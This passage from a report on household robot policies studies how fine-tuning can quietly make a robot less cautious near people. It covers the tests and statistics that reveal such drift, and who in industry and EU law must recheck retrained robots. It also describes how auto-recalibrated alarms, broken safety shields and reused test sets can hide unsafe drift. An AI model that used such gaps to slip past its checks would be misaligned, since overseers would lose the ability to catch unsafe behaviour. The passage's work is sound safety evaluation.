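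Automatic recalibration can also remove a warning sign. Jadhav and colleagues adjust the alarm threshold only after successful runs and aim for false alarms in 10% of them. Each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. If retraining raises the scores of all successful runs, false alarms become frequent at first, but the threshold then climbs until they occur in only about one in ten successful runs again. This keeps the robot usable, but someone who checks only the recent alarm rate would not notice that the policy had changed.

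These detectors also learn from task success, so a refitted detector learns to give a low score to runs in which the robot clears the table but brushes past a child. To detect silent drift, the manufacturer would have to label near misses and unsafe contact in runs of the retrained policy, separately from task success.

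## Which tests reveal the drift, and how many trials do they need?

The most direct test runs the factory policy and the updated policy in the same dangerous scenes and compares what they do. About 300 trials without a violation support the claim that the violation rate is below 1%. Showing that an update has raised the rate from 1% to 3% can take more than 600 trials of each version.

### Why success on the new task reveals little

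Drift matters most in scenes nobody recorded. The natural check after an update, whether the robot can now do what its owner taught it, uses the scenes she recorded, where training has fitted the policy directly. In Case A, where the owner demonstrated in an empty room, the robot would pass easily because nobody stands near it during the check.

Two policies with the same success rate can differ in safety. In tabletop simulations by Fan and colleagues, the models InternVLA-M1 and π0.5 succeeded almost exactly as often as each other, but InternVLA-M1 was safe in 81.5% of episodes and π0.5 in 77.6%. On one group of tasks, eighteen policies averaged 94.7% success but only 68.3% safety.

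Developers of ordinary software models have the same problem. *Alteron* (2026) ran four versions of a text classifier on one fixed test set and measured how well each handled altered inputs. It flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons. Compressing the model caused the most, which suggests compression can preserve the main score while making the model less stable.

### The same hazard suite for both versions

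For each scene in the hazard suite, the tester fixes the position of every object and dummy, the robot's starting posture, the instruction and the safety-layer settings, so that both versions start from the same situation. In simulation, the tester can run each scene with the safety layer on, to see what a person would experience, and with it off, to see what the policy does by itself.

Comparing results scene by scene reveals more than comparing totals. Suppose the factory policy is safe in 95 of 100 scenes and the updated policy in 93. The update may have made two scenes unsafe, or made seven unsafe and five others safe. If all seven involve a child, the small difference in totals is badly misleading. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar check for world models, which predict the results of actions. The check keeps every individual result and treats a worse one as a reason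 to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

Results on some scenes will change by chance. McNemar's test uses only the scenes where the two versions differ. If the update had no effect on safety, each of these scenes would be equally likely to go either way. Seven scenes lost and five gained would then be unremarkable, but a split of twelve to two, or one more lopsided, would occur only about 1.3% of the time, counting both directions.

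Chance can change a trial's outcome even when the policy and starting point stay the same. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, ran the same policy twice from the same 100 simulated starting points. The total number of successes was identical, but 22 episodes had a different outcome. Testers should therefore first compare the factory policy with itself to see how many scenes change outcome without any update. They should also run each scene several times.

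This test can reveal drift within the safety layer's limits as well as beyond them, provided the tester records speeds and distances, not just violations. It cannot reveal a danger that the suite doesn't cover.

### Pairs of safe and dangerous scenes

A hazard suite may show that an updated robot carries out more of the dangerous tasks without showing why. *HazardArena* pairs each dangerous scene with a harmless version, which helps to show whether the robot has become less cautious or more skilled.

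Suppose the factory policy completes 80% of the harmless tasks and commits to 10% of the dangerous ones, meaning that it carries them almost to the point of no return. If the updated policy completes 82% of the harmless tasks and commits to 45% of the dangerous ones, its skill has hardly changed, so it has probably lost caution. If another policy goes from 20% to 70% on the harmless tasks and from 18% to 65% on the dangerous ones, it has mainly gained skill.

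The intermediate stages show how the policy refuses. The arm may hold still and never begin an attempt, or it may begin one by approaching, then turn back before committing. An update might change the first kind of refusal into the second, bringing the arm much closer to the person while the number of completed dangerous tasks stays at zero.

These pairs test which tasks a robot will do, but not how carefully it does them. An update could double the speed at which the arm carries a plate past a child's face without changing either rate.

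### Replaying stored recordings

A manufacturer can also compare two versions of a policy without moving a robot. It stores camera images, joint readings and instructions from earlier operation, feeds them to both versions and compares the commands they output.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) used a small version of this test in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* to confirm that one part of their system had stayed frozen. That part's output on 100 stored states remained byte-for-byte identical through 20 rounds of training elsewhere in the system. A fine-tuned policy will almost always produce some differences, so the tester has to find where they occur.

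An average over all frames can hide the important ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 frames contain a person, and the updated policy moves 0.4 metres per second faster in those frames but exactly as before in the rest. The average difference is:

$$\frac{200 \times 0.4 + 9{,}800 \times 0}{10{,}000} = 0.008 \text{ metres per second}$$

A change can look negligible when averaged over all frames, so the tester should report frames with people or hazards separately. The tester should also report whether the arm became faster or slower. The comparison must use the final commands in physical units to catch a changed action scale as well. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, the original and fine-tuned versions need the same random numbers or many samples per frame.

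The main weakness of replay is that the recorded images don't change in response to the updated policy's actions. If the updated policy moves the arm towards a person, the next image still shows the arm where the factory policy left it, so replay misses errors that build up over several seconds. A large difference between the two policies' actions near people is a good reason to run full trials, but a small difference is not enough to approve the update.

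### Logging corrections and near misses

Once the robot is in use, its safety layer provides further evidence. Its log should contain each command before and after correction, since corrections can hide drift. In Case B, where the owner demonstrated beside the arm, the layer would go from never intervening to intervening once on every approach. In Case A, it would not intervene, but the log would still record the higher speeds that the policy had started to command near people.

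Interventions per approach to a person are a more useful measure than interventions per hour, which could rise when children are home for a school holiday and be mistaken for drift. The size of each correction matters too, since cutting a command from 0.51 to 0.50 metres per second and cutting it from 0.80 to 0.50 both count as one intervention.

An intervention count is only useful if the safety layer works properly. Qin and colleagues tested a simulated shield that reduced violations by 98% to 100% on five tasks by stopping the robot. A programming error gave the shield a gripper position of zero at every step, which was inside a forbidden zone, so the shield blocked every action. Because the experiment did not record task success, the motionless robot looked almost perfectly safe. With the correct positions, the shield still blocked the arm in 75% to 100% of steps because the zone was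 badly placed, and no task succeeded. A shield like this would produce nearly the same count for a safe policy and an unsafe one. Before relying on the count, a tester should check that the shield receives the robot's real position and allows a movement known to be safe.

Near misses can show a change before any violation occurs. In every episode, the tester records the smallest distance between the arm and a person, and the arm's highest speed within a metre of that person. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting near misses together with the frequency and severity of violations, the delay before each intervention and whether the robot recovered. They also want the record to include rejected trials and resets, because a robot can hurt someone during a test that its manufacturer later discards.

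Like a distance limit, these measurements miss force and dangerous objects, so they need to accompany the paired scenes, not replace them.

### Going back to earlier conditions

A policy can get steadily worse even if every version passes a comparison with the one before it. This problem is known in drug testing as bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it by simulating updates to diagnostic software.

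One study of diagnostic software measured the share of ill patients the software detected and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. An update could be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures swapped roles each time. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. After twelve such updates, both would be 7.5 points lower, although no single update had exceeded the margin. An approval rule that compared each version only with the last approved one allowed this decline.

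Comparing each version only with the original is not enough either. In another simulation, where the software first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, this rule accepted large losses as long as the result was still acceptable next to the original. Feng and colleagues instead compare each candidate with every version approved so far. This was stricter than comparing only with the last version, and it gave somewhat lower average performance in the second simulation.

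A robot's manufacturer would keep the factory policy and every approved update, and rerun the original hazard tests after each new training run. The tests should include rooms and tasks from months ago, because an owner who has just taught the robot to fold towels will probably not check how it behaves around a hot pan.

### Comparing updated and frozen robots

Near misses can increase because a robot's surroundings changed rather than because of the update. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested fourteen unchanged policies in simulation, running each 8,000 times in a stable scene and 8,000 times in a matching scene that changed partway through. Depending on the policy, 20.8% to 56.1% of the episodes that succeeded in the stable scene failed when the scene changed. A rearranged kitchen could therefore make a robot perform much worse even if its policy stayed the same.

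To separate the two causes, a tester needs a frozen robot that keeps the old policy in the same surroundings. Suppose near misses with the updated robot rise from 4 to 11 per 100 approaches, while those with the frozen robot rise from 4 to 9. The estimated effect of the update is:

$$(11 - 4) - (9 - 4) = 2 \text{ near misses per 100 approaches}$$

The other five probably come from the changed surroundings. A comparison that lacked the frozen robot would have blamed the update for all seven.

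Two robots may also differ in wear, camera position or how often people approach them. Switching one robot between the old and new policies in random order avoids much of this problem. The robot should switch only when its arm is at rest and holding nothing, with the safety layer on. The test still exposes the family to a policy that may have become less safe, so the hazard suite has to come first.

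### How many clean trials are enough?

If a policy violates a safety rule in 1% of trials, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent trials is 0.99 to the power n. This falls below 5% at 299 trials:

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

299 trials without a violation support a violation rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If one violation occurs, the requirement rises to 473 trials. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without a violation, and even that limit may be too lenient for serious harm. A robot that approaches people 20 times a day and breaks a rule in 0.1% of approaches breaks it about once every 50 days.

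The calculation applies only to the kinds of scene the tester sampled. Repeating one scene 299 times supports a claim about that scene, but not about the rest of the house.

Physical tests are usually much smaller. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting, because people have to reset the scene and large policies respond slowly. After 50 trials without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. After 20, it could be as high as 13.9%.

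Detecting a change between two versions takes more trials, because chance affects both results. A common approximation for the number of trials per version is:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting changes in either direction, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives about 765 trials per policy, and a slightly more accurate version gives about 770.

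Matching the starting conditions can reduce the number of trials needed. In the best case, every scene that is unsafe with the factory policy is also unsafe with the updated one, and the update adds violations in another 2% of scenes. About 390 matched scenes are enough in that case. If the two outcomes in each scene are unrelated, the number stays at about 770. Yu's 22 changed episodes suggest that real tests will often fall between these extremes.

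Measurements such as distance need far fewer trials. Suppose the smallest distance to a person varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and an update reduces the average by 0.1 metres. With the same error rates, the number per version is:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.1^2}{0.1^2} \approx 16$$

A manufacturer with time for only 50 physical trials would learn more about drift from measuring distances and speeds than from counting collisions. But the average distance is a poor guide to rare accidents, which depend on the few closest approaches.

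### Checking the results before the test is over

Testers often look at the results early and run more trials if the answer is unclear. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the false-positive rate, because a convincing difference could appear by chance at each look.

Yu measured the effect by simulating comparisons of two equally good policies, with a look after every 100 episodes up to 1,200. McNemar's test, meant to give a false result 5% of the time, did so in 16.1% of the simulated comparisons. The table compares it with other rules for accepting a new policy as better at its task:

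| Rule | Accepts a policy that is no better | Detects a real gain of 8 points | Average number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, gain of at least 12 points | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| McNemar's test at every look | 16.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Betting test | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Mixture sequential test | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The last two rules let the tester check the results repeatedly as they come in. A betting test can be adapted to safety. The tester starts with an imaginary 1 euro and uses only the scenes where exactly one version was unsafe. For each scene, before seeing which version it was, she bets half her money that it was the updated one. A correct bet multiplies her money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. If the update has not made the robot less safe, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that she ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. She can stop as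 soon as she does. Eight correct bets in a row are enough, since 1.5 to the power 8 is about 25.6.

The guarantee depends on testing both versions under comparable conditions in each pair of episodes. When Yu simulated disturbances that affected only one version, false acceptance rates rose to between 11.8% and 50.5% for the tests that compare episode by episode. Testing the factory policy in morning light and the updated one in the evening could cause the same problem.

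Snyder and colleagues designed another sequential test, called STEP, for small numbers of robot trials. The researcher chooses the permitted error and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the test either picks the better policy or continues with another pair. If the evidence is still weak when it reaches the maximum, it makes no decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

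### Errors over many updates

An owner who adds a task every month creates twelve updates a year. Suppose each one has a violation rate exactly at the 1% limit and should therefore fail. A test with a 5% error rate wrongly passes each with a probability of 5%. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is:

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

To keep the total error probability within 5%, the manufacturer can allow each test an error probability of 5%/12, or about 0.42%. Each update then needs 546 clean trials instead of 299, or 6,552 over the year. This works even when the tests are not independent, because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities.

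A single limit on bad approvals over the robot's whole life would become impractical, because each new update would receive a smaller share of it. Feng and colleagues instead limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the last 15 time points. Once a test leaves the window, its share becomes available again. This keeps testing practical, but bad approvals can still accumulate over a long enough life.

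### Why a reused test set loses value

A hazard suite becomes less informative when people use its results to choose the next update. Suppose an engineer trains up to ten versions of a policy, stopping when one passes, and every version's true failure rate is exactly at the allowed limit. If each version gets a fresh test with a 5% chance of passing a policy at that limit, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. With a fixed suite, the engineer may also add training data for exactly the scenes that failed, so the policy improves only on those scenes.

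In Yu's own project, the best of 27 evaluations of 100 episodes each had a success rate of 63%. Over 1,200 episodes, the same policy succeeded only 56.5% of the time. In simulation, picking the best of 27 such results overstated the true rate by 9.8 points on average.

A manufacturer needs a fixed test suite to compare versions and fresh scenes to judge them fairly. It can let engineers use one set of scenes freely and keep another locked until the final decision. Yu's software enforced such a lock by refusing and logging attempts to read the final test early. The manufacturer should replace the locked scenes after each use. When a suite grows, Zhou and colleagues advise either retesting earlier versions on the whole suite or comparing versions only on a part that stays the same.

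### What simulation can and cannot replace

Simulation makes it practical to run hundreds of trials. In Yu's tests, a standard version of π0.5 took 29 seconds per simulated episode on one task, so 546 trials would take about 4.4 hours on one processor. The same number of physical trials would take about 18 hours at two minutes each, including time to reset the scene. In simulation, testers can also put a child in the arm's path without endangering anyone, and start both versions of the policy from exactly the same position.

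Testing in simulation cannot establish that the real robot is safe. Zhou and colleagues call for physical checks of sensor errors, motor limits and control timing, because a simulator reproduces contact and motion only approximately. A drift that depends on how a dark sleeve looks in the real cameras' images might not appear in simulation.

One practical approach is to run the large comparison in simulation and repeat a random sample of scenes on the real arm with dummies. If the simulated and physical results often disagree, the simulated violation rate is not a sound basis for accepting the update. Thirty physical trials without a violation are a useful check on the simulator, but by themselves they only support a violation rate below 9.5%.

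### Published tests between versions

The experiment by Qin and colleagues is the closest published regression test of robot policies that a brief literature search found. It used a simulated task in which two arms put a peg into a hole. In each of four runs, the researchers made three damaged versions of the new policy by adding random noise to its weights, twelve in all.

One approval gate ran the old and new versions for 30 fresh episodes each and accepted the new version if its average reward was no more than 10% below the old one's. The gate rejected all twelve versions damaged by added noise, but these were easy to catch because the noise had reduced their reward by 16.0% to 36.4%. It also rejected an average of 22.5% of versions without added noise. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because ordinary training may have made those versions worse.

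Without the gate, the damaged versions reduced the robot's reward by an average of 14.5%. The experiment measured reward, not safety, and random noise is a crude substitute for fine-tuning. A household policy could start moving the robot faster near people while its task reward rises, and this gate would accept it.

Yu's acceptance rules are also based only on task success. They prevented false acceptances well but did not find the best policy. On the one training run tested, taking the final version gave 60.0% success on held-out tasks, while choosing by measured scores gave between 50.0% and 54.4%. The versions that did best on the tasks used for choosing were not the ones that did best on the held-out tasks. A hazard suite could mislead in the same way if its scenes are not typical of the home.

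### Rejecting an update when the evidence is insufficient

An ordinary comparison often treats the absence of a proven difference as good news. With 30 trials per version, even a serious rise in violations could easily go undetected, and the update would pass. The Seldonian framework, named after a fictional character, reverses this burden of proof. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, require a learning algorithm to satisfy:

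$$\Pr\left(g(a(D)) \le 0\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the model the algorithm produces from that data. g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. δ is the maximum allowed probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable model. For a robot, g could be the updated policy's violation rate minus 1%, with δ set at 5%.

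The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a candidate and the rest to test whether the candidate meets the safety condition with enough confidence. If the candidate fails this test, the algorithm returns "no solution found", even when the candidate has shown no fault. A robot manufacturer could follow the same rule by training on the owner's recordings, testing in separate hazard scenes and keeping the old policy unless the results show with enough confidence that the new one meets the safety limit. Thirty trials without a violation would still lead the manufacturer to reject the new policy, because its true violation rate could be as high as 9.5%.

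Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes, in which an algorithm adjusted insulin doses. A standard algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm made no such change in 200 simulated trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Thomas and colleagues used, works for any bounded measurement but requires 14,979 trials without a violation to support a violation rate below 1%. The calculation for yes-or-no outcomes requires only 299.

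Safe updates will sometimes fail too. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% is well within the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation. A manufacturer can reduce these rejections by running more trials and permitting a few violations.

The framework limits only the behaviour somebody has defined. If g counts collisions, the framework will not stop an update that makes the robot hand over knives. Only comparing the update with the old policy is also too weak a condition, because the old policy may be unsafe. The manufacturer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a limit on how much worse any measure may become.

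### Restoring an earlier policy

If drift passes the tests and appears later, the manufacturer can restore an earlier policy, but only if it notices the problem. Qin and colleagues also tested detection, in another set of runs where they accepted every update and restored the previous version when reward fell more than 15% below its recent median. The detector caught nine of twelve damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses occurred in the same run, where reward fell by slightly less than 15%. In a further test with milder damage, the detector never reacted because the drop in reward was too small to trigger it.

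The damaged policy had already been in use by the time the detector reacted. In a home, people would have been near the robot during that time, and a rollback can't undo an injury or a broken glass, so it is a poor substitute for testing before release.

The previous version may not be safe enough to restore. If the arm's speed near people has risen a little with each of six updates, going back one step removes only the last increase. The manufacturer needs to keep the factory policy and every approved version since, each with its own test results. Those results may be out of date if the robot's brakes have worn or the family has moved house, so the manufacturer should run the restored policy through the hazard suite again.

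When the old weights are restored, other parts of the system must be restored too. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, the software restored an old policy but not the record of its best past performance, so later training could compare new versions with one already discarded. A household robot might similarly keep an alarm threshold or a reference set of "normal" movements from the drifted policy.

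The timing of the switch also matters because the restored policy may be unable to continue a movement that the newer one began. An arm holding a hot pan should put it down before the switch. Afterwards the robot no longer has the new skill, and if the owner trains it again on the same forty recordings with the same settings, the drift will probably return.

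## Who retrains deployed robots, and who must check them afterwards?

Businesses already retrain robots on their own recordings, and developers of robot models use customers' data to train new versions. European law does not clearly require a new safety assessment when only the robot's policy changes, so whether anyone checks the retrained robot may depend on what the companies involved agree.

### Three routes to new weights

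A deployed robot can get new weights when a customer fine-tunes its policy, when the maker trains a common update on many customers' recordings, or when the robot trains itself. Customer fine-tuning has two rows in the table, one for customers who hold the weights and one for customers who don't.

| Route | Who sees the recordings | Who can test the new policy | Who can restore the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
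| Customer fine-tunes weights it holds | Customer | Customer | Customer, if it kept a copy |
| Customer fine-tunes on the developer's servers | Customer and developer | Customer on the robot, developer in simulation | Developer, or the customer if the service keeps old versions |
| Maker trains an update on pooled recordings | Maker | Maker, before release | Maker |
| Robot trains itself | Possibly nobody | Whoever set up an automatic test | Whoever arranged for the robot to store old weights |

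The people who know a home often can't test the robot's policy. An owner knows her kitchen and her child's habits, but she has no test dummies or suite of hazard tests. The manufacturer may have both but never learn that she retrained the robot.

### Fine-tuning by customers

Physical Intelligence, which developed π0 and π0.5, released π0's weights and code in February 2025. It expected people mainly to fine-tune them on small to medium amounts of data from their own robots. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them without telling the company, and the company cannot recall a version that turns out to be unsafe.

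Customers fine-tune the company's newer models through an online service instead. Physical Intelligence announced a beta version of this service, the Pi API, on 13 October 2026. Customers upload data, fine-tune a model and run it on their robots over the internet. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that Physical Intelligence manages the computers used for training and asks applicants how many hours of remote-control recordings they have. According to the article, developers prefer to keep their models in the cloud because a company that builds its own robots could easily steal weights stored on them.

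This arrangement lets a customer test how the model behaves, but not archive the weights. The customer can go back to an earlier version only if Physical Intelligence still offers it.

Customers must apply for access to the beta. 中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, notes that they still have to connect and adjust their robots, check them on site and deal with failures. 中村 also describes how a customer can improve a robot by watching where it fails and collecting data for those situations, such as more demonstrations of grasping if it often drops clothes. This process corrects the failures people notice, but if a robot folds every shirt while its elbow passes close to a worker's head, its success at folding gives the customer no reason to collect more data.

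Google DeepMind has offered fine-tuning since June 2025, when *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) introduced a VLA that runs on the robot itself. Developers can adapt it to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. The company had trained it only for ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, but also adapted it to a pair of Franka arms and to the Apollo humanoid. Access was limited to selected "trusted testers", as is access to the successor that Google DeepMind described in July 2026.

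### What Google DeepMind advises

The successor's model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits, gives much more detail on the benefits of fine-tuning than on its effect on safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) has two graphs of how success rates rose with the hours of data per task, but no such graph for safety. Both graphs are for robots introduced only in the last stage of the model's training. On the SO101 arm, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3%, compared with a rise from 0% to 6.7% for the earlier model. On a Dexmate robot, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, compared with 13.3% to 33.3% for the earlier model.

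According to the card, Google DeepMind ran safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) on specific robots. It tracked collision rates, motion quality and how well the model coped with unfamiliar conditions, but the card gives no results. Google DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on standing robots with two arms, and the card puts the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control outside its scope. The family's robot in the first section, which has two arms on a wheeled base, would therefore fall outside that scope even before any fine-tuning.

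Google DeepMind recommends several layers of protection. A separate reasoning model should judge whether a task is dangerous, and low-level controllers should plan collision-free paths and control balance and force. The robot should also have safety mechanisms specific to its hardware. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), which covers the earlier model, recommended similar layers but did not mention balance.

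Neither card recommends that customers repeat safety tests after fine-tuning. Parada's announcement comes closest, as it recommends testing the complete system on a semantic safety benchmark and red-teaming it at all levels. A careful customer would do this with the fine-tuned version, since that is the one the customer will run. But the announcement does not mention retesting after each training run or comparing the new policy with the old one.

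### Updates trained on pooled recordings

Two of Physical Intelligence's partners have shown how useful customers' recordings can be. Weave Robotics folds laundry with its robots, including at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. In a comparison that Physical Intelligence (2026) published, adding Weave's data to the pretraining of π0.6 reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%. (Here an intervention means that a remote worker takes over, not that a safety layer corrects a command.)

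Ultra's remote workers also step in when the model has trouble, and their corrections become training data for its next version. These corrections are meant to get orders packed properly, so they may not cover near misses with people.

1X, which makes the home robot NEO, has been open about wanting data from households. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) repeats the remark and reports that owners must approve each remote takeover and can declare parts of the home off limits, and that 1X can blur people in the operator's view. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* suggests that remote operation sessions also train the robot's AI.

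Blurring protects the family's privacy, but it could make a child's movements harder for the operator to follow. If 1X also blurred the training images, the policy would have less information about what the operator was avoiding.

A pooled update puts the same policy on many robots, so the maker can pay for one thorough test that thousands of owners could never run separately. But any mistake in the update also reaches all of those robots. 1X says its factory can build 10,000 robots a year. If each robot in a fleet that size broke a safety rule once every 50 days, the fleet would break it 200 times a day. Releasing the update to a small group first would limit the damage, and the robots still running the old policy would serve as the frozen comparison.

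### Robots that train themselves

Companies describe self-training mostly as a goal or a research result. In January 2026, 1X (2026) presented a "world model" for NEO. When a user makes a request, a video model generates images of what the robot might do next, and a second model computes the movements that would produce those images. 1X says this lets NEO collect its own data and master new abilities by itself. But planning a new movement does not change either model's weights, and 1X calls the system a first step, so the announcement is not evidence that NEO retrains itself in customers' homes.

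Physical Intelligence has published methods that retrain a policy on its own experience. One uses reinforcement learning to make π*0.6 succeed more often and work faster on real tasks, and another improves speed on precise tasks with a few hours of data. A home version of either method would need to penalise unsafe behaviour in every training run, because otherwise a robot can lose its cautious behaviour, as the KUKA arm did.

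If a robot trained itself overnight, its owner might never see the recordings. The new policy would have to pass an automatic test before it could run in the morning.

### A fixed model in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were not in the model's training data. Robots running the model tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. According to Market Business News, they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Index, Figure's collection of data on human behaviour. Gulf News adds that Figure used a fixed version of the system for each task, and that nobody has yet independently peer-reviewed the results. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app the company uses to collect behaviour data directly from people.

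A fixed policy helps with safety because the maker can test exactly the version that customers will use, and data recorded in their homes cannot change it. It can still behave badly in an unfamiliar home. The robots failed 44% of the trials, which gives makers and customers a strong reason to want further training. The reported results count completed tasks, so they do not show whether a fixed policy is safer around people.

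### How much of this is already happening

The documented cases of customer fine-tuning come from businesses and researchers. According to Understanding Robots, Physical Intelligence's partners have used its models to scoop earth on a building site, harvest strawberries, portion ingredients in commercial kitchens and help feed cows. Another developer, Generalist, opened a waiting list for its models on the same day as the Pi API, but its application form does not mention fine-tuning.

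There is much less evidence from households. In April 2026, 1X was sending new robots to its laboratory and to internal home tests, and planned its first customer shipments for later that year (1X, 2026). Contrary Research's *1X* states that initial consumer deployments have begun, but this investor profile is weak evidence of how many robots are in homes or what their recordings are used for. None of these companies' announcements describes a product that lets a family retrain the policy itself. The owner with forty demonstrations therefore illustrates what the technology allows, not a service people can already buy.

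### When retraining counts as a substantial modification

The European Union's main law on changes to a machine after its sale will be the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. 1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027, so a NEO sold in Europe would probably arrive after that date.

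The regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change has to meet all of these conditions:

- Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new guards or protective devices necessary that involve changing the existing safety control system, or it requires extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

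Fine-tuning is a digital change, so it meets the condition about how the change is made. It is harder to decide whether the manufacturer foresaw it. A manufacturer that sells fine-tuning as a feature has planned for customers to retrain the robot. But it may not have foreseen that one customer's recordings would double the arm's speed near people, and the definition does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

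Retraining probably most often falls short of being a substantial modification because it creates no need for new protective devices. In Case A, retraining raises the robot's speed near a person from 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second, below the cap of 0.5. If the manufacturer's original risk assessment accepted 0.5 metres per second beside a person, the robot needs no new protection and the retraining is not a substantial modification. If the assessment accepted that cap only because the policy normally slowed the robot to 0.2, the higher speed might make a stricter safety layer necessary. The answer therefore depends on the risk assessment, which the customer may never have seen.

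Baker McKenzie (2025) expects the new definitions to require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. This is somewhat circular for silent drift, because the formal duty to reassess depends on whether the change has increased a risk, and a business can't know that until it has tested the retrained policy.

A business that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. The regulation exempts a non-professional user who modifies her own machine for her own use. It is therefore possible that nobody has a duty to reassess a robot after its owner retrains it at home.

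### When the machine changes by itself

The Machinery Regulation has separate rules for "self-evolving" behaviour. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. One is safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving. A learned system that detects people and stops a robot arm could belong to this category.

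A policy that clears tables would probably not count as having a safety function, provided that separate components carry out the safety functions. Manufacturers have a reason to declare that it has none, because this simplifies the assessment. But if the policy slows the robot down near a child, that behaviour then has no legal status as a safety function, and losing it may not count as a safety-function fault.

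The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only machines that keep learning on their own, or also a policy that changes when a person starts a training run. For any machine the term covers, the manufacturer must consider hazards from the changes it can foresee and intends. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and the control system must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space. That limit would not rule out an arm clearing the table faster beside a child, because the arm would still be doing its defined task in its defined space.

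### The AI Act's rule on foreseen changes

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with planned retraining. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment.

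The exemption covers changes to the system and to its performance. A provider that wrote only "customers may fine-tune this model" would arguably not have determined the resulting performance. It could instead specify the training method, the maximum number of recordings and the highest violation rate allowed after training. A training run would then need no new assessment if it stayed within those limits, but might need one if it exceeded them. This approach would suit silent drift, because a loss of caution that pushed violations above the allowed rate would be a measurable breach of the provider's own plan.

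Since July 2026, however, the rule no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only the provisions named in Article 2(2) of the AI Act still apply to machinery that uses AI, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The official reason, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, is that applying both laws together might lead to overlaps.

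The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a supplementary law that it adopts itself. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the deadline is 2 August 2028 and the act must reflect the relevant requirements of the AI Act. The act might not include the rule on foreseen changes, because that rule is part of the AI Act's assessment procedures, not its technical requirements for high-risk systems. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change for machinery as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

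The Machinery Regulation might not cover some home robots. It excludes household appliances that EU laws on electrical or radio equipment already cover, and it is debatable whether a general-purpose robot is such an appliance. If it is, the AI Act's own rule could still matter. The Act's duties for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028.

### Liability and technical standards

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 gives manufacturers a financial reason to do a new assessment, although it does not require one. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

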